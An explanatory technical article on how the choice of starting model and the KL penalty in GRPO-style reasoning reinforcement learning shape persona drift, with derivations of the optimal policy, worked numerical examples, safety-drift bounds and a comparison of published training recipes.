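# How the starting model and the KL penalty affect persona drift in reasoning reinforcement learning

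## Reasoning RL, its starting models, and what counts as persona drift

Reasoning reinforcement learning (reasoning RL), also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trains a large language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a problem in mathematics, code or logic, a checker marks each final answer right or wrong, and an update to the model's weights makes the right solutions more likely. The best-known model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. The reward depends on correctness, but the update acts on the whole model, so it can also change the model's tone, how it describes itself and how readily it refuses requests. How much these traits change depends partly on which model the developer starts from and whether the training objective includes a penalty for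 moving away from a reference model.

### From base model to reasoning model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not yet act as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages, compares how two models continue the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about governors, senators, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops.

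Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first of the later stages. It trains the model on fixed example responses, token by token, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference training follows. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. A model trained this way is called a chat model or an instruction-tuned model.

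Reasoning RL can start from a chat model or from a base model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm described below, started from an instruction-tuned mathematics model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) skipped SFT and applied RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, on the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit the model's exploration. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. Reasoning RL from a base model has since been called zero RL, where "zero" refers to the missing fine-tuning. The run still included some hint of an assistant, because the template around every training problem began "A conversation between User and Assistant" and described how the Assistant thinks before it answers.

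### One training step

Both DeepSeek papers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This algorithm treats the model in training as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

For example, a policy might write four responses to the prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", whose answer is 77. Two end in 77, one ends in 78 because it counts 1 as a prime, and one ends in 75 because it leaves out 2. The checker assigns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO then computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The mean here is 0.5. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) divides by the size of the group when calculating the standard deviation, which makes it 0.5 as well. The advantages are then +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one of the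 four responses were correct, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others' would be −0.58, so a correct response counts for more when it is rare. When all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal.

Every token in a response receives the same advantage. If both correct responses opened with "We need" and both wrong ones with "I think", the update would reinforce "We need" along with the arithmetic. Over many problems such coincidences tend to cancel out, unless a way of speaking correlates with correct answers, which is one way a reward for mathematics can change a model's voice.

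Written per response, the objective that GRPO maximises is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)}.$$

Here *q* is the prompt, *G* the number of responses in the group, *oᵢ* one of those responses and *Aᵢ* its advantage. The ratio *ρᵢ* compares the response's probability under the policy now, π_θ, with its probability under the policy that wrote it, π_old. Multiplying the ratio by the advantage gives the learning signal: the objective rises when good responses become more probable and bad ones less so. (*DeepSeekMath* does the same calculation token by token and averages over the response.)

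The clip removes the incentive to change the policy too much on one batch of samples. With ε at 0.2, raising the ratio above 1.2 for a response with advantage +1 doesn't increase the objective any further, and neither does lowering it below 0.8 for a response with advantage −1. The last term is the KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the policy moves away from the reference policy, π_ref.

### KL divergence and the reference policy

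Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose the prompt is "Who are you?" and only two responses exist, one in the character of an AI assistant and one in some other character. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the trained policy gives them 0.5 each. The divergence of the trained policy from the reference is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), which is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. The divergence of the reference from the trained policy is about 0.37. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

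The order of the two distributions matters because the KL divergence weights outcomes by the first one. The divergence is large with the policy first when the policy often produces something the reference rarely would, and with the reference first when the policy stops producing something the reference often would. GRPO's formula puts the policy first, but Vojnovic and Yun showed that the estimator in *DeepSeekMath* has a different gradient from the divergence it estimates. They also showed that, where training converges, the penalty in effect acts as if the reference came first.

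The reference policy is a frozen model, usually the one from which training started. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty against the reward. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 0.001, so the divergence of 0.51 in the example would give a penalty of about 0.02 with DeepSeekMath's setting and 0.0005 with R1-Zero's, compared with advantages of around 1. Setting β to zero removes the penalty. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, omits the penalty, and *AgentMath* (2025) follows DAPO in doing so.

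Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but they compare it with different policies. Clipping compares it with the policy that wrote the current batch, which itself changes during training. With ε at 0.2, a response that starts with a probability of 0.001 can become a fifth more likely in each round of sampling without being clipped, and after 35 rounds its probability is above one half. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 updates with new samples every 16 updates, or 650 rounds. Clipping therefore limits each update but not the total change over training. It may not limit individual updates either. Lambert points out that many developers take a single gradient step per batch, so the current and old policies are the same and the clip never applies. In the first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, the developers set ε to 10, which lets the ratio of new to old probability reach 11.

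Only the KL penalty refers to a fixed starting point, and only while the reference policy stays unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps (a reference reset), because the policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps. From step 400 on, the penalty no longer measured distance from the base model.

### Persona and its measures

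A persona is the stable pattern of voice, traits, values and self-description in a model's responses. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a base model can play many characters by predicting what each might say, and later training teaches it to play a particular one, the helpful and harmless AI assistant. Persona drift here means a change of persona that training causes. Lu and colleagues use the term for a model's slide out of character during a conversation, with its weights unchanged.

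Pronoun use is one visible part of a persona. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person when solving problems, whereas DeepSeek-R1 writes "I" more often. The developers created this difference by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1 on thousands of examples of first-person reasoning before its RL. They did so because users find such text more engaging, but they warn that it may also lead users to trust the model more than they should.

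Most studies measure only part of the pattern. Trait questionnaires score a model's answers to questions about its personality, often on the Big Five dimensions of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These scores measure how the model describes itself. A model may rate itself as patient and still write curt replies, and a base model may answer as a different imagined respondent on each attempt.

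In judged role-play, a second model rates how far the first takes on a character. Lu and colleagues wrote prompts for 275 roles, collected 1,200 responses for each role, and had a judge label them as full, partial or no role-play. They also asked models for their names while in a role. When told to be a debugger, Qwen 3 32B gave its own name and maker. After the researchers pushed its internal state away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. These tests show how easily a prompt can move a model out of its assistant persona, but they depend on the judge's rubric and provide little evidence about the model's character when nobody has asked for a role.

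Refusal and toxicity rates cover only a small part of a persona and vary greatly with the prompt, though they are easy to count. The three chat models in the same study gave harmful responses to 0.5–4.5% of plain harmful questions, but to 65.3–88.5% when the prompt first assigned them a compliant character. Counting refusals can also miss a change in behavior. When the researchers pushed these models towards the assistant persona, harmful responses became much rarer, mostly because the models offered harmless alternatives. Refusals accounted for only a small part of the drop.

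Other studies look for directions in a model's activations, the numerical states inside the network as it processes text. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activations during role-play from the average during ordinary assistant responses, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position on this axis had only a moderate correlation with harmful responses on the next turn (between 0.39 and 0.52). The "angel" and "demon" roles lie about equally far from the assistant, even though the demon is more harmful. Training may also change what a direction represents, which makes it harder to compare a model before and after training.

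Diversity is the degree to which responses to one prompt differ from one another. It should fall when a model settles into a single persona, but also when it settles on a single way of solving equations. Low diversity cannot be used to identify which persona is left.

### Four combinations

Training each of the two starting models with and without a KL penalty gives four kinds of run. The table applies when the reference policy is the starting model and stays fixed.

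| Starting model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | The run begins with an assistant persona, and the penalty pulls back towards it | The run begins with an assistant persona, and no term in the objective pulls back towards it |
| Base model | The run begins without a settled persona, and the penalty pulls back towards that state | The run begins without a settled persona, and no term in the objective pulls back towards that state |

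*DeepSeekMath* belongs in the upper left cell. DeepSeek-R1-Zero belongs in the lower left for its first 400 steps, but fits the table badly after that because of the resets. An example for the lower right is a GRPO run in Lambert's *Lecture 10*, which started from the base model OLMo-2-7B with β set to zero. Over about a million sampled responses, the reward rises, while the divergence from the starting model rises and then fluctuates.

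The same penalty therefore has different effects in the two rows. Suppose again that a chat model answers "Who are you?" as an assistant nine times in ten, and a base model three times in ten. A policy that answers as an assistant nine times in ten has a divergence of zero from the chat model and 0.79 from the base model. The penalty protects the assistant persona when the chat model is the reference, but it discourages the policy from consistently adopting that or any other persona when the base model is the reference.

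The contrast is weaker in practice for two reasons. First, reasoning RL computes the penalty on responses to mathematics and code problems, not on responses to questions about identity, so any effect on self-description is indirect. Second, when the base model is the reference, it scores text in the same template that the policy uses. The penalty therefore favours the base model's predictions of how a transcript between a User and an Assistant continues, which cover a narrower range of text than the base model could produce in general.

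Studying drift therefore means different things for the two starting models. For a chat model, it means finding out how much of the assistant persona survives training. A base model has no assistant persona to lose, so it means finding out which persona forms. If a zero-RL model refuses fewer harmful requests than a chat model, that may be because it never learned to refuse them.

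## What theory says a KL penalty can and cannot hold in place

For one prompt and a fixed reference policy, the trade-off between reward and KL penalty has an exact solution. This solution predicts how much of a persona should remain after reasoning RL from either starting model, but real training violates its assumptions in known ways.

Authors differ on which direction of the KL divergence they call "reverse". Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use the term for KL(π‖π_ref), with the policy first. Vojnovic and Yun use it for KL(π_ref‖π), with the reference first.

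### The reweighted reference

Take a single prompt, and let π(y) be the probability of response *y* and r(y) its reward. The textbook objective has the policy first in the divergence:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The probabilities must add up to one, and a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces this. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero yields

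$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

Here β and λ are the same for every response. Solving for π(y) therefore leaves the reference probability, a factor that depends on the reward, and a constant *Z* that makes the total one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted by exp(reward/β).

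Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyzes a checker that awards 1 or 0. At the optimum, the probability of each correct response rises by a factor of e^(1/β) relative to every wrong one. If the reference policy is right half the time, the optimal policy is right 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.995% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is about 72 billion, so the optimal policy would almost always solve a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts.

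The factor is the same for all correct responses, so their relative proportions don't change. If the reference model gives correct answers in an assistant's voice three times as often as in bare notation, the optimal policy does too, at any β above zero.

As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to its correct responses. Dymetman calls this the filtered model and shows that, of all the policies that are always right, it has the smallest KL(policy ‖ reference). That divergence equals −log *A*, where *A* is the reference's accuracy. The divergence is 0.69 if the reference is right half the time and 2.3 if it is right a tenth of the time. Even a tiny β therefore keeps the optimal policy as close to the reference as perfect accuracy allows.

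### From responses to styles

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, applied this result to styles, by which they mean such things as tone, vocabulary, formatting and adherence to a persona. Let π_ref(s) be the share of the reference's responses in style *s*, and μ(s) the fraction of those that are correct. Training multiplies the correct fraction by e^(1/β) and leaves the rest alone, so the style as a whole gains a factor of e^(1/β)μ + (1 − μ). Rearranged, this gives

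$$\pi^*(s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\left[1+\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)\mu(s)\right].$$

A style's new share is its old share times a term that grows with its accuracy, rescaled so that the shares add up to one.

Oh and colleagues derive the equation from a model in which a response consists of a style and a line of reasoning, a persona prompt affects only the choice of style, and the checker ignores style. They call the separation of style from reasoning an interpretive assumption, since the two are entangled in practice. For a single prompt, the equation holds without these assumptions for any rule that sorts responses into groups, as long as the reward is 1 or 0. The assumptions matter for their claims about persona prompts, which require a style to be equally accurate whichever prompt produced it.

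Suppose a model answers mathematics problems in one of two styles. In the assistant voice, it greets the user and explains each step, and it is right 50% of the time. In bare working, it writes only equations and a result, and it is right 70% of the time. If the reference is a chat model, it uses the assistant voice with probability 0.90. If the reference is a base model, that probability is 0.20.

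At β = 1, the assistant voice gains a factor of 1 + 1.718 × 0.5 = 1.86 and bare working a factor of 1 + 1.718 × 0.7 = 2.20. With the chat reference, the assistant voice's new share is 0.90 × 1.86 / (0.90 × 1.86 + 0.10 × 2.20), or about 0.88. The same calculation for other settings gives the following:

| β | Assistant share, chat reference | Accuracy, chat reference | Assistant share, base reference | Accuracy, base reference |
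|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 52% | 0.20 | 66% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 75% | 0.17 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.15 | 99% |
| Approaching 0 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.15 | 100% |

With the chat model as the reference, accuracy rises from 52% to 100% while the assistant voice's share falls by three percentage points. Switching the reference to the base model changes that share by about seventy points at every value of the KL coefficient β. β has little influence because, however small it gets, the odds of the assistant voice against bare working cannot fall below 5/7 of their starting value, which is the ratio of the assistant voice's accuracy to that of bare working.

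The result depends on the two accuracies being fairly close. If the assistant voice were right only 5% of the time, its share with the chat reference would fall to 0.82 at β = 1 and to 0.39 as β approaches zero. In that limit, a style that never produced a correct answer would vanish. The equation therefore predicts that reasoning RL removes the parts of a persona that interfere with solving problems and mostly preserves those that do little harm.

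### Removing the penalty

Setting β to exactly zero is different from letting it approach zero. Without the penalty, the objective is the probability of a correct answer, and any policy that is always right scores 1. One such policy answers everything in the assistant voice, another writes only bare working, and every mixture of the two also scores 1. Dymetman describes the objective as flat over this set of policies, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves the same for responses to a mathematics problem.

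The last row of the table therefore doesn't apply to a run without a penalty. With β at 0.001, the objective still scores the mixture of 0.87 and 0.13 slightly higher than any other perfectly accurate policy. With β at zero, it scores all perfectly accurate policies equally, and the final style depends on where the optimizer starts, how large its steps are and which responses it samples. The starting model can still have a strong influence through the training process rather than the objective, particularly because on-policy RL tends to stay near its start even without a penalty.

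*Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the divergence between the policy and the reference model, KL(π‖π_ref), into two terms. The first compares the total probability they give to right and wrong answers, and the second compares how they spread probability among the answers within each group. Only the second term pulls the mixture of correct answers back towards the reference. This matters for persona drift because two correct answers can differ in persona and still earn the same reward.

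### Resetting the reference

The formula also shows what reference resets like those in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training do if each stage reaches its optimum. The first stage multiplies the reference by e^(r/β). Its result becomes the new reference, which the second stage multiplies by e^(r/β) again. After *K* stages,

$$\pi_K(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)^K=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/K)},$$

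which is the optimum of a single stage with a coefficient of β/K.

In the example with the chat reference, one stage at β = 1 lowers the assistant voice's share from 0.90 to 0.88 and raises accuracy to 73% for the assistant voice and 86% for bare working. A second stage, starting from those values, lowers the share to 0.87, the same as one stage at β = 0.5.

R1-Zero's 10,400 steps make up 26 such stages, so its coefficient of 0.001 would correspond to about 0.00004 without resets. This makes no visible difference in the style equation, because 0.001 is already small enough to give the limiting result. The correct responses keep the proportions they had in the first reference, however many resets follow.

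If a stage stops somewhere other than its optimum, resetting the reference makes the resulting drift permanent. Suppose the assistant voice ends the first stage at 0.60 by chance in sampling. The next reference then also has it at 0.60, so the penalty works to preserve that value. A fixed reference would have kept pulling the policy towards the original mixture.

### If training can only choose between styles

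Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, start from the same objective, with the policy first in the divergence, and arrive at a different formula. In their model, every response follows one of a finite number of token paths, meaning patterns of generation. On a given prompt, path *k* has a fixed success rate g(k) and a fixed safety rate h(k). The optimum then reweights whole paths by their success rates:

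$$p^*(k)\ \propto\ p_{\mathrm{ref}}(k)\,e^{g(k)/\beta}.$$

The style equation takes the exponential of each response's reward and then averages within the style, whereas Cho and colleagues average first and then take the exponential. They do so because they treat each path's success rate as fixed, so training can change how often the model uses a path but not how accurate that path is.

The two formulas agree at large β and disagree completely at small β. We can treat the two voices in the example as two paths. Switching entirely to bare working raises the average reward from 0.52 to 0.70. The chat reference gives bare working a probability of 0.10, so the switch produces a divergence KL(policy ‖ reference) of log 10, about 2.3. At β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.09, half of the 0.18 gain in reward, and the assistant voice almost disappears.

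*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses a similar competition between strategies, using a penalty with the reference first. One strategy still takes nearly everything once its lead in reward is large compared with β, though the others decline more slowly. For the chat reference in the example, the assistant voice's share under each formula is:

| β | Training reweights each response | Training reweights whole voices, policy first | Training reweights whole voices, reference first |
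|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.87 | Practically 0 | 0.0045 |

When the base model is the KL reference and β = 0.04, the formula from Cho and colleagues gives the assistant voice a share of 0.002. Both starting models then end up writing their working without the assistant voice, so the choice between them hardly matters.

Whether the starting model matters more than β therefore depends on what training can change. If training can make the assistant voice as accurate as bare working, reward gives no advantage to dropping that voice. If training can only select the voice that is already more accurate, a small β lets that voice replace the other completely. Reasoning RL does make models more accurate, so assuming fixed success rates is too pessimistic. But the objective doesn't require accuracy to improve equally in every voice, and a real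 run probably lies between the two formulas.

### Bounds on safety drift

Cho and colleagues use their formula to limit how far training can change the probability of a safe response. Write w(k) = e^(g(k)/β) for the weight that training gives to a path. Their first bound is

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h]\right|\ \le\ \frac{\left|\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(h,w)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}.$$

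The covariance measures whether the paths that succeed more often are safer or less safe than the others. The bound is an equality because the trained model's safety rate equals E[hw]/E[w] under the reference.

If success and safety are statistically independent across the paths, the covariance is zero and so is the drift. Cho and colleagues suggest that well-designed rewards achieve this, for instance by giving zero reward outside the task. In their experiments, models kept their safety guardrails after reasoning RL. But independence is an assumption about the reference policy and the task. It would fail if a cautious style were less accurate, or if the terse style that suits algebra also left out warnings.

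Suppose the assistant voice is safe 98% of the time and bare working is safe 80% of the time. The chat reference is then safe 96.2% of the time. Under the formula from Cho and colleagues, training lowers this to 95.8% at β = 1 and to 81.0% at β = 0.04. The correlation between success and safety is the same in both cases, but the drift is about forty times larger with the smaller coefficient.

Their second bound doesn't need independence:

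$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h]\right|\ \le\ \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},\qquad \chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k\frac{(P(k)-Q(k))^2}{Q(k)}.$$

The χ² divergence is another measure of distance between distributions, used here with the trained policy as its first argument. In the example, it gives an upper bound of 0.065 on the drift at β = 1, where the actual drift is 0.0035. At β = 0.04 the bound is 2.8, which is uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

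### Prompts outside the training set

All of these results describe responses to training prompts, the only prompts on which GRPO's objective computes a reward or a penalty. If those prompts are all mathematics problems, two policies that respond identically to them get the same score for any β and any reference model, even if one answers "Who are you?" as an AI assistant and the other as a ship's captain.

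The zero-drift proof doesn't cover the prompts that safety tests use when a run trains only on mathematics. The proof says that on a harmful request that earns no reward, all paths have a success rate of zero, so the optimal policy equals the reference and safety doesn't change. This assumes an objective that includes harmful requests and penalises movement away from the reference on them, but a mathematics-only run computes no penalty on such requests.

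Training on some prompts also affects responses to others, because the same weights produce every response. An update that shortens explanations in algebra may also shorten them in conversation, and a KL penalty that limits the change in algebra may limit it in conversation too. How far either effect spreads to other prompts depends on the network, and the formulas have no term for it.

Oh and colleagues describe a related problem. Standard reasoning RL favours the accurate styles among those the model uses by default on a problem. When a user then asks the model to play a character, it uses styles that were rare or absent in training, and the learned preference may not suit them. To address this, they add randomly chosen persona prompts to the training problems, so that the reward and the KL penalty also apply to such styles.

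### Runs that stop short of the optimum

Dymetman gives two reasons why a real model may not reach the reweighted reference. A neural network cannot represent every distribution over responses, and gradient methods don't always find the best distribution it can represent.

He illustrates this with a toy language of three tokens (0, 1 and 2) and sequences of length three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can't directly match the last token to the first, but it can repeat one token throughout. Training puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 when β is 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone when β is 0.1. The filtered model would give about 49% to the other six correct sequences.

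The same type of model could have come much closer to the filtered model. After training, its total variation distance from the filtered model (the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any set of outcomes) settled at about 0.67, whereas the best version Dymetman found was at 0.37. At small β, any gain in accuracy outweighs the added distance from the reference, and the easiest way to be accurate is to repeat one reliable answer. Collapse also occurred when he used gradient ascent at small β to train a model that could represent the filtered model exactly.

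For personas, this suggests that the small losses in the style equation are a best case. A network may settle on whichever voice it can most easily make reliable and drop others that are equally correct. This would usually be a voice the starting model already uses often, but the toy model doesn't establish this for language models.

Researchers disagree about what pushes a policy to collapse. Li and colleagues attribute much of the pressure to the KL penalty with the policy as its first argument, because it penalizes the policy little for abandoning some of the reference's responses. In their experiments, this penalty led to a single style of solution, while one with the reference first preserved several. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to the reward objective and argues that the penalty opposes it. The exact solution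 fits the second account better. With the policy first, the optimum keeps all correct responses in the same proportions as in the reference, so the penalty alone cannot cause collapse among them. It may still be too weak to prevent collapse in a network that falls short of the optimum.

### Why published values of β are hard to compare

The KL coefficient in a training recipe is not the β in the formulas, and two runs with the same coefficient may have penalties of different strengths.

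The β needed to reach a given accuracy depends on how accurate the starting model is. According to Dymetman, an optimum that is right 90% of the time requires a β of 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the reference is already right 90% of the time, even an infinite penalty meets the target. An experiment that trains a base model and a chat model with the same β therefore gives them optima with different accuracies, unless both start out equally accurate on the task.

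GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that, for large groups, this is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and using a coefficient of βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. On a problem that the model solves half the time, σ is 0.5, so a β of 0.04 acts like 0.02. At 90% accuracy it acts like 0.012, and at 99% like 0.004. The penalty is therefore weaker, relative to the reward, on problems that the model solves almost every time.

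Many implementations also average the loss over the tokens of each response. This divides the reward signal and the penalty by the same length, so the balance between them within a response stays the same, but each token in a long response has less influence than one in a short response. Chatty answers therefore get a weaker push per token than terse ones when they are correct, and a weaker correction when they are wrong. The style equation does not include length. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the same recipe gives different results in three widely used libraries, TRL, veRL and Open-R1, because their default ways of averaging differ.

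The KL penalty adds up over tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses this to explain why a model rewarded for agreeing with the majority answer may change only its final answer, because changing the reasoning throughout would add a penalty at many more tokens. For a persona, the size of the penalty depends on whether the reference model can already produce the new voice. If it can, most of the penalty falls on the opening words, because once a response has begun in that voice, the reference model assigns high probability to continuing in it. If the reference model would never sustain the voice, nearly every token adds to the penalty.

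### The gradient of GRPO's penalty

GRPO's penalty in effect puts the reference first because of how training uses its estimate of the divergence. For a response sampled from the policy, the estimate is

$$D=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}-1.$$

In the earlier "Who are you?" example, the policy answers as an assistant half the time and the reference does so nine times in ten. The estimate is 0.21 for an answer as an assistant and 0.81 for any other answer. These average to 0.51, which equals KL(π_θ‖π_ref), so the estimate is correct on average as a measurement of that divergence.

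Training uses its gradient, though. A change in the policy affects the divergence in two ways: it changes the value for each response and it changes how often each response occurs. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that differentiating the estimate on a fixed set of samples captures only the change in value. For GRPO's estimate, the result is the gradient of the divergence with the reference first, KL(π_ref‖π_θ). They also examined two other common estimates, and each behaves differently when a developer adds it to the loss:

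| Estimate | Formula | Average value | Average gradient as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log(π_θ/π_ref) | KL(π_θ‖π_ref) | Zero |
| k2 | ½(log(π_θ/π_ref))² | Only approximately KL(π_θ‖π_ref) | That of KL(π_θ‖π_ref) |
| k3, used in GRPO | π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1 | KL(π_θ‖π_ref) | That of KL(π_ref‖π_θ) |

A run with k1 in the loss reports a KL coefficient but has no working penalty, only added noise.

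These results treat a response as a single choice. For a sequence, Tang and Munos show that a loss computed token by token also leaves out each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens. If an opening phrase leads into an unfamiliar persona, the loss does not penalize that phrase for the divergence that follows. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares the options with the correct gradient for whole responses when the model trains on its own current samples, and finds that only subtracting k1 from the reward is unbiased. It also reports that training was unstable with k1 in the loss but stable with k3 in the loss, despite the bias.

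Some libraries have changed their code in response. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an option in verl (also written veRL) that reports the value of k3 and uses the gradient of k2. *What Broke & Why* recommends putting k1 in the reward. A recipe that mentions only "a KL penalty of 0.001" could refer to any of these.

How much this matters for a persona depends on how close training gets to its optimum. Vojnovic and Yun derived the policies that GRPO leaves unchanged. For such a policy, each response's probability is its reference probability times 1/(1 − *x*), where *x* is the response's advantage over a typical one, divided by β. With rewards of 1 and 0, all correct responses have the same *x*, so they keep their relative proportions, as they do under the textbook penalty. In the example, the assistant voice again approaches 0.87 from the chat reference and 0.15 from the base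 reference. The rule for resets changes, however, because multiplying *K* of these factors doesn't give the factor for β/*K*.

Away from the optimum, the order of the two distributions in the KL penalty makes a large difference. Suppose the reference answers as an assistant 90% of the time, in a simple two-way model where training adjusts the log-odds of that answer. When the policy still answers as an assistant half the time, the pull on the log-odds is 0.55 with the policy first, as in the textbook penalty, and 0.40 with the reference first, as in GRPO's version. When the policy does so only 1% of the time, the pull is 0.07 for the textbook penalty and 0.89 for GRPO's. The textbook penalty therefore barely pulls on a persona that has nearly vanished, which is when GRPO's version pulls hardest.

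But GRPO can exert that pull only through the responses it samples. In the second case, about 99% of the pull comes from the one response in a hundred in which the assistant still appears. A group of eight or sixteen samples will usually contain no such response, so most updates do little to restore the persona.

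## What developers' training recipes do about the KL penalty

DeepSeek kept a KL penalty, setting β to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Many later recipes have no penalty. Lambert says developers of reasoning models often dropped it to help the models learn.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) give different reasons for setting the KL coefficient β to zero. Both trained base models. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also set β to zero, but trained models that already reason in a chat format. The company Reflection instead made identity a separate training task, which it describes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

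| Recipe | Starting model | β | Reference resets | Stated reason | Persona measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.001 | Every 400 steps | For the resets: the policy moves far from its first reference | Pronoun use, described in words |
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B base | 0 | No reference | Long reasoning moves far from the initial model anyway | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | 0 | No reference | A rule-based reward stays accurate wherever the policy goes | None |
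| Ivison and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, with a chat template | 0 | No reference | A small penalty softened collapse but lowered reward | None |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Reflection's own model after a short SFT | Not stated | Not stated | None given | Refusal rates; a judge also scored identity during training |

These recipes differ in almost everything else, so comparing their scores can't show what the KL penalty contributed. DAPO reached 50% on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's run from the same base model reached 47% in twice as many training steps, and Liu and colleagues reached 43.3% with a 7-billion-parameter model, different training problems and a modified version of GRPO. DAPO's developers added their techniques one at a time, starting from plain GRPO at 30%, but removing the penalty was not among the five changes they measured. The scores also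 measure only accuracy, so they would not reveal persona drift that left the model's answers correct.

### What the penalty was for

The penalty comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. Liu and colleagues explain that this reward model learns from responses generated by the reference policy, so its scores are reliable only for similar text. A KL penalty keeps the policy's responses similar enough for the scores to be reliable. *DAPO* gives a different reason for the penalty, which is that RLHF is meant to align a model's behavior without moving it too far from the initial model.

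The KL penalty can keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward, and it can keep the model close to its starting behavior. These purposes are easy to confuse because the same term serves both, but only the second concerns persona. A developer who no longer needs the penalty to protect the reward may still want it to preserve the model's persona.

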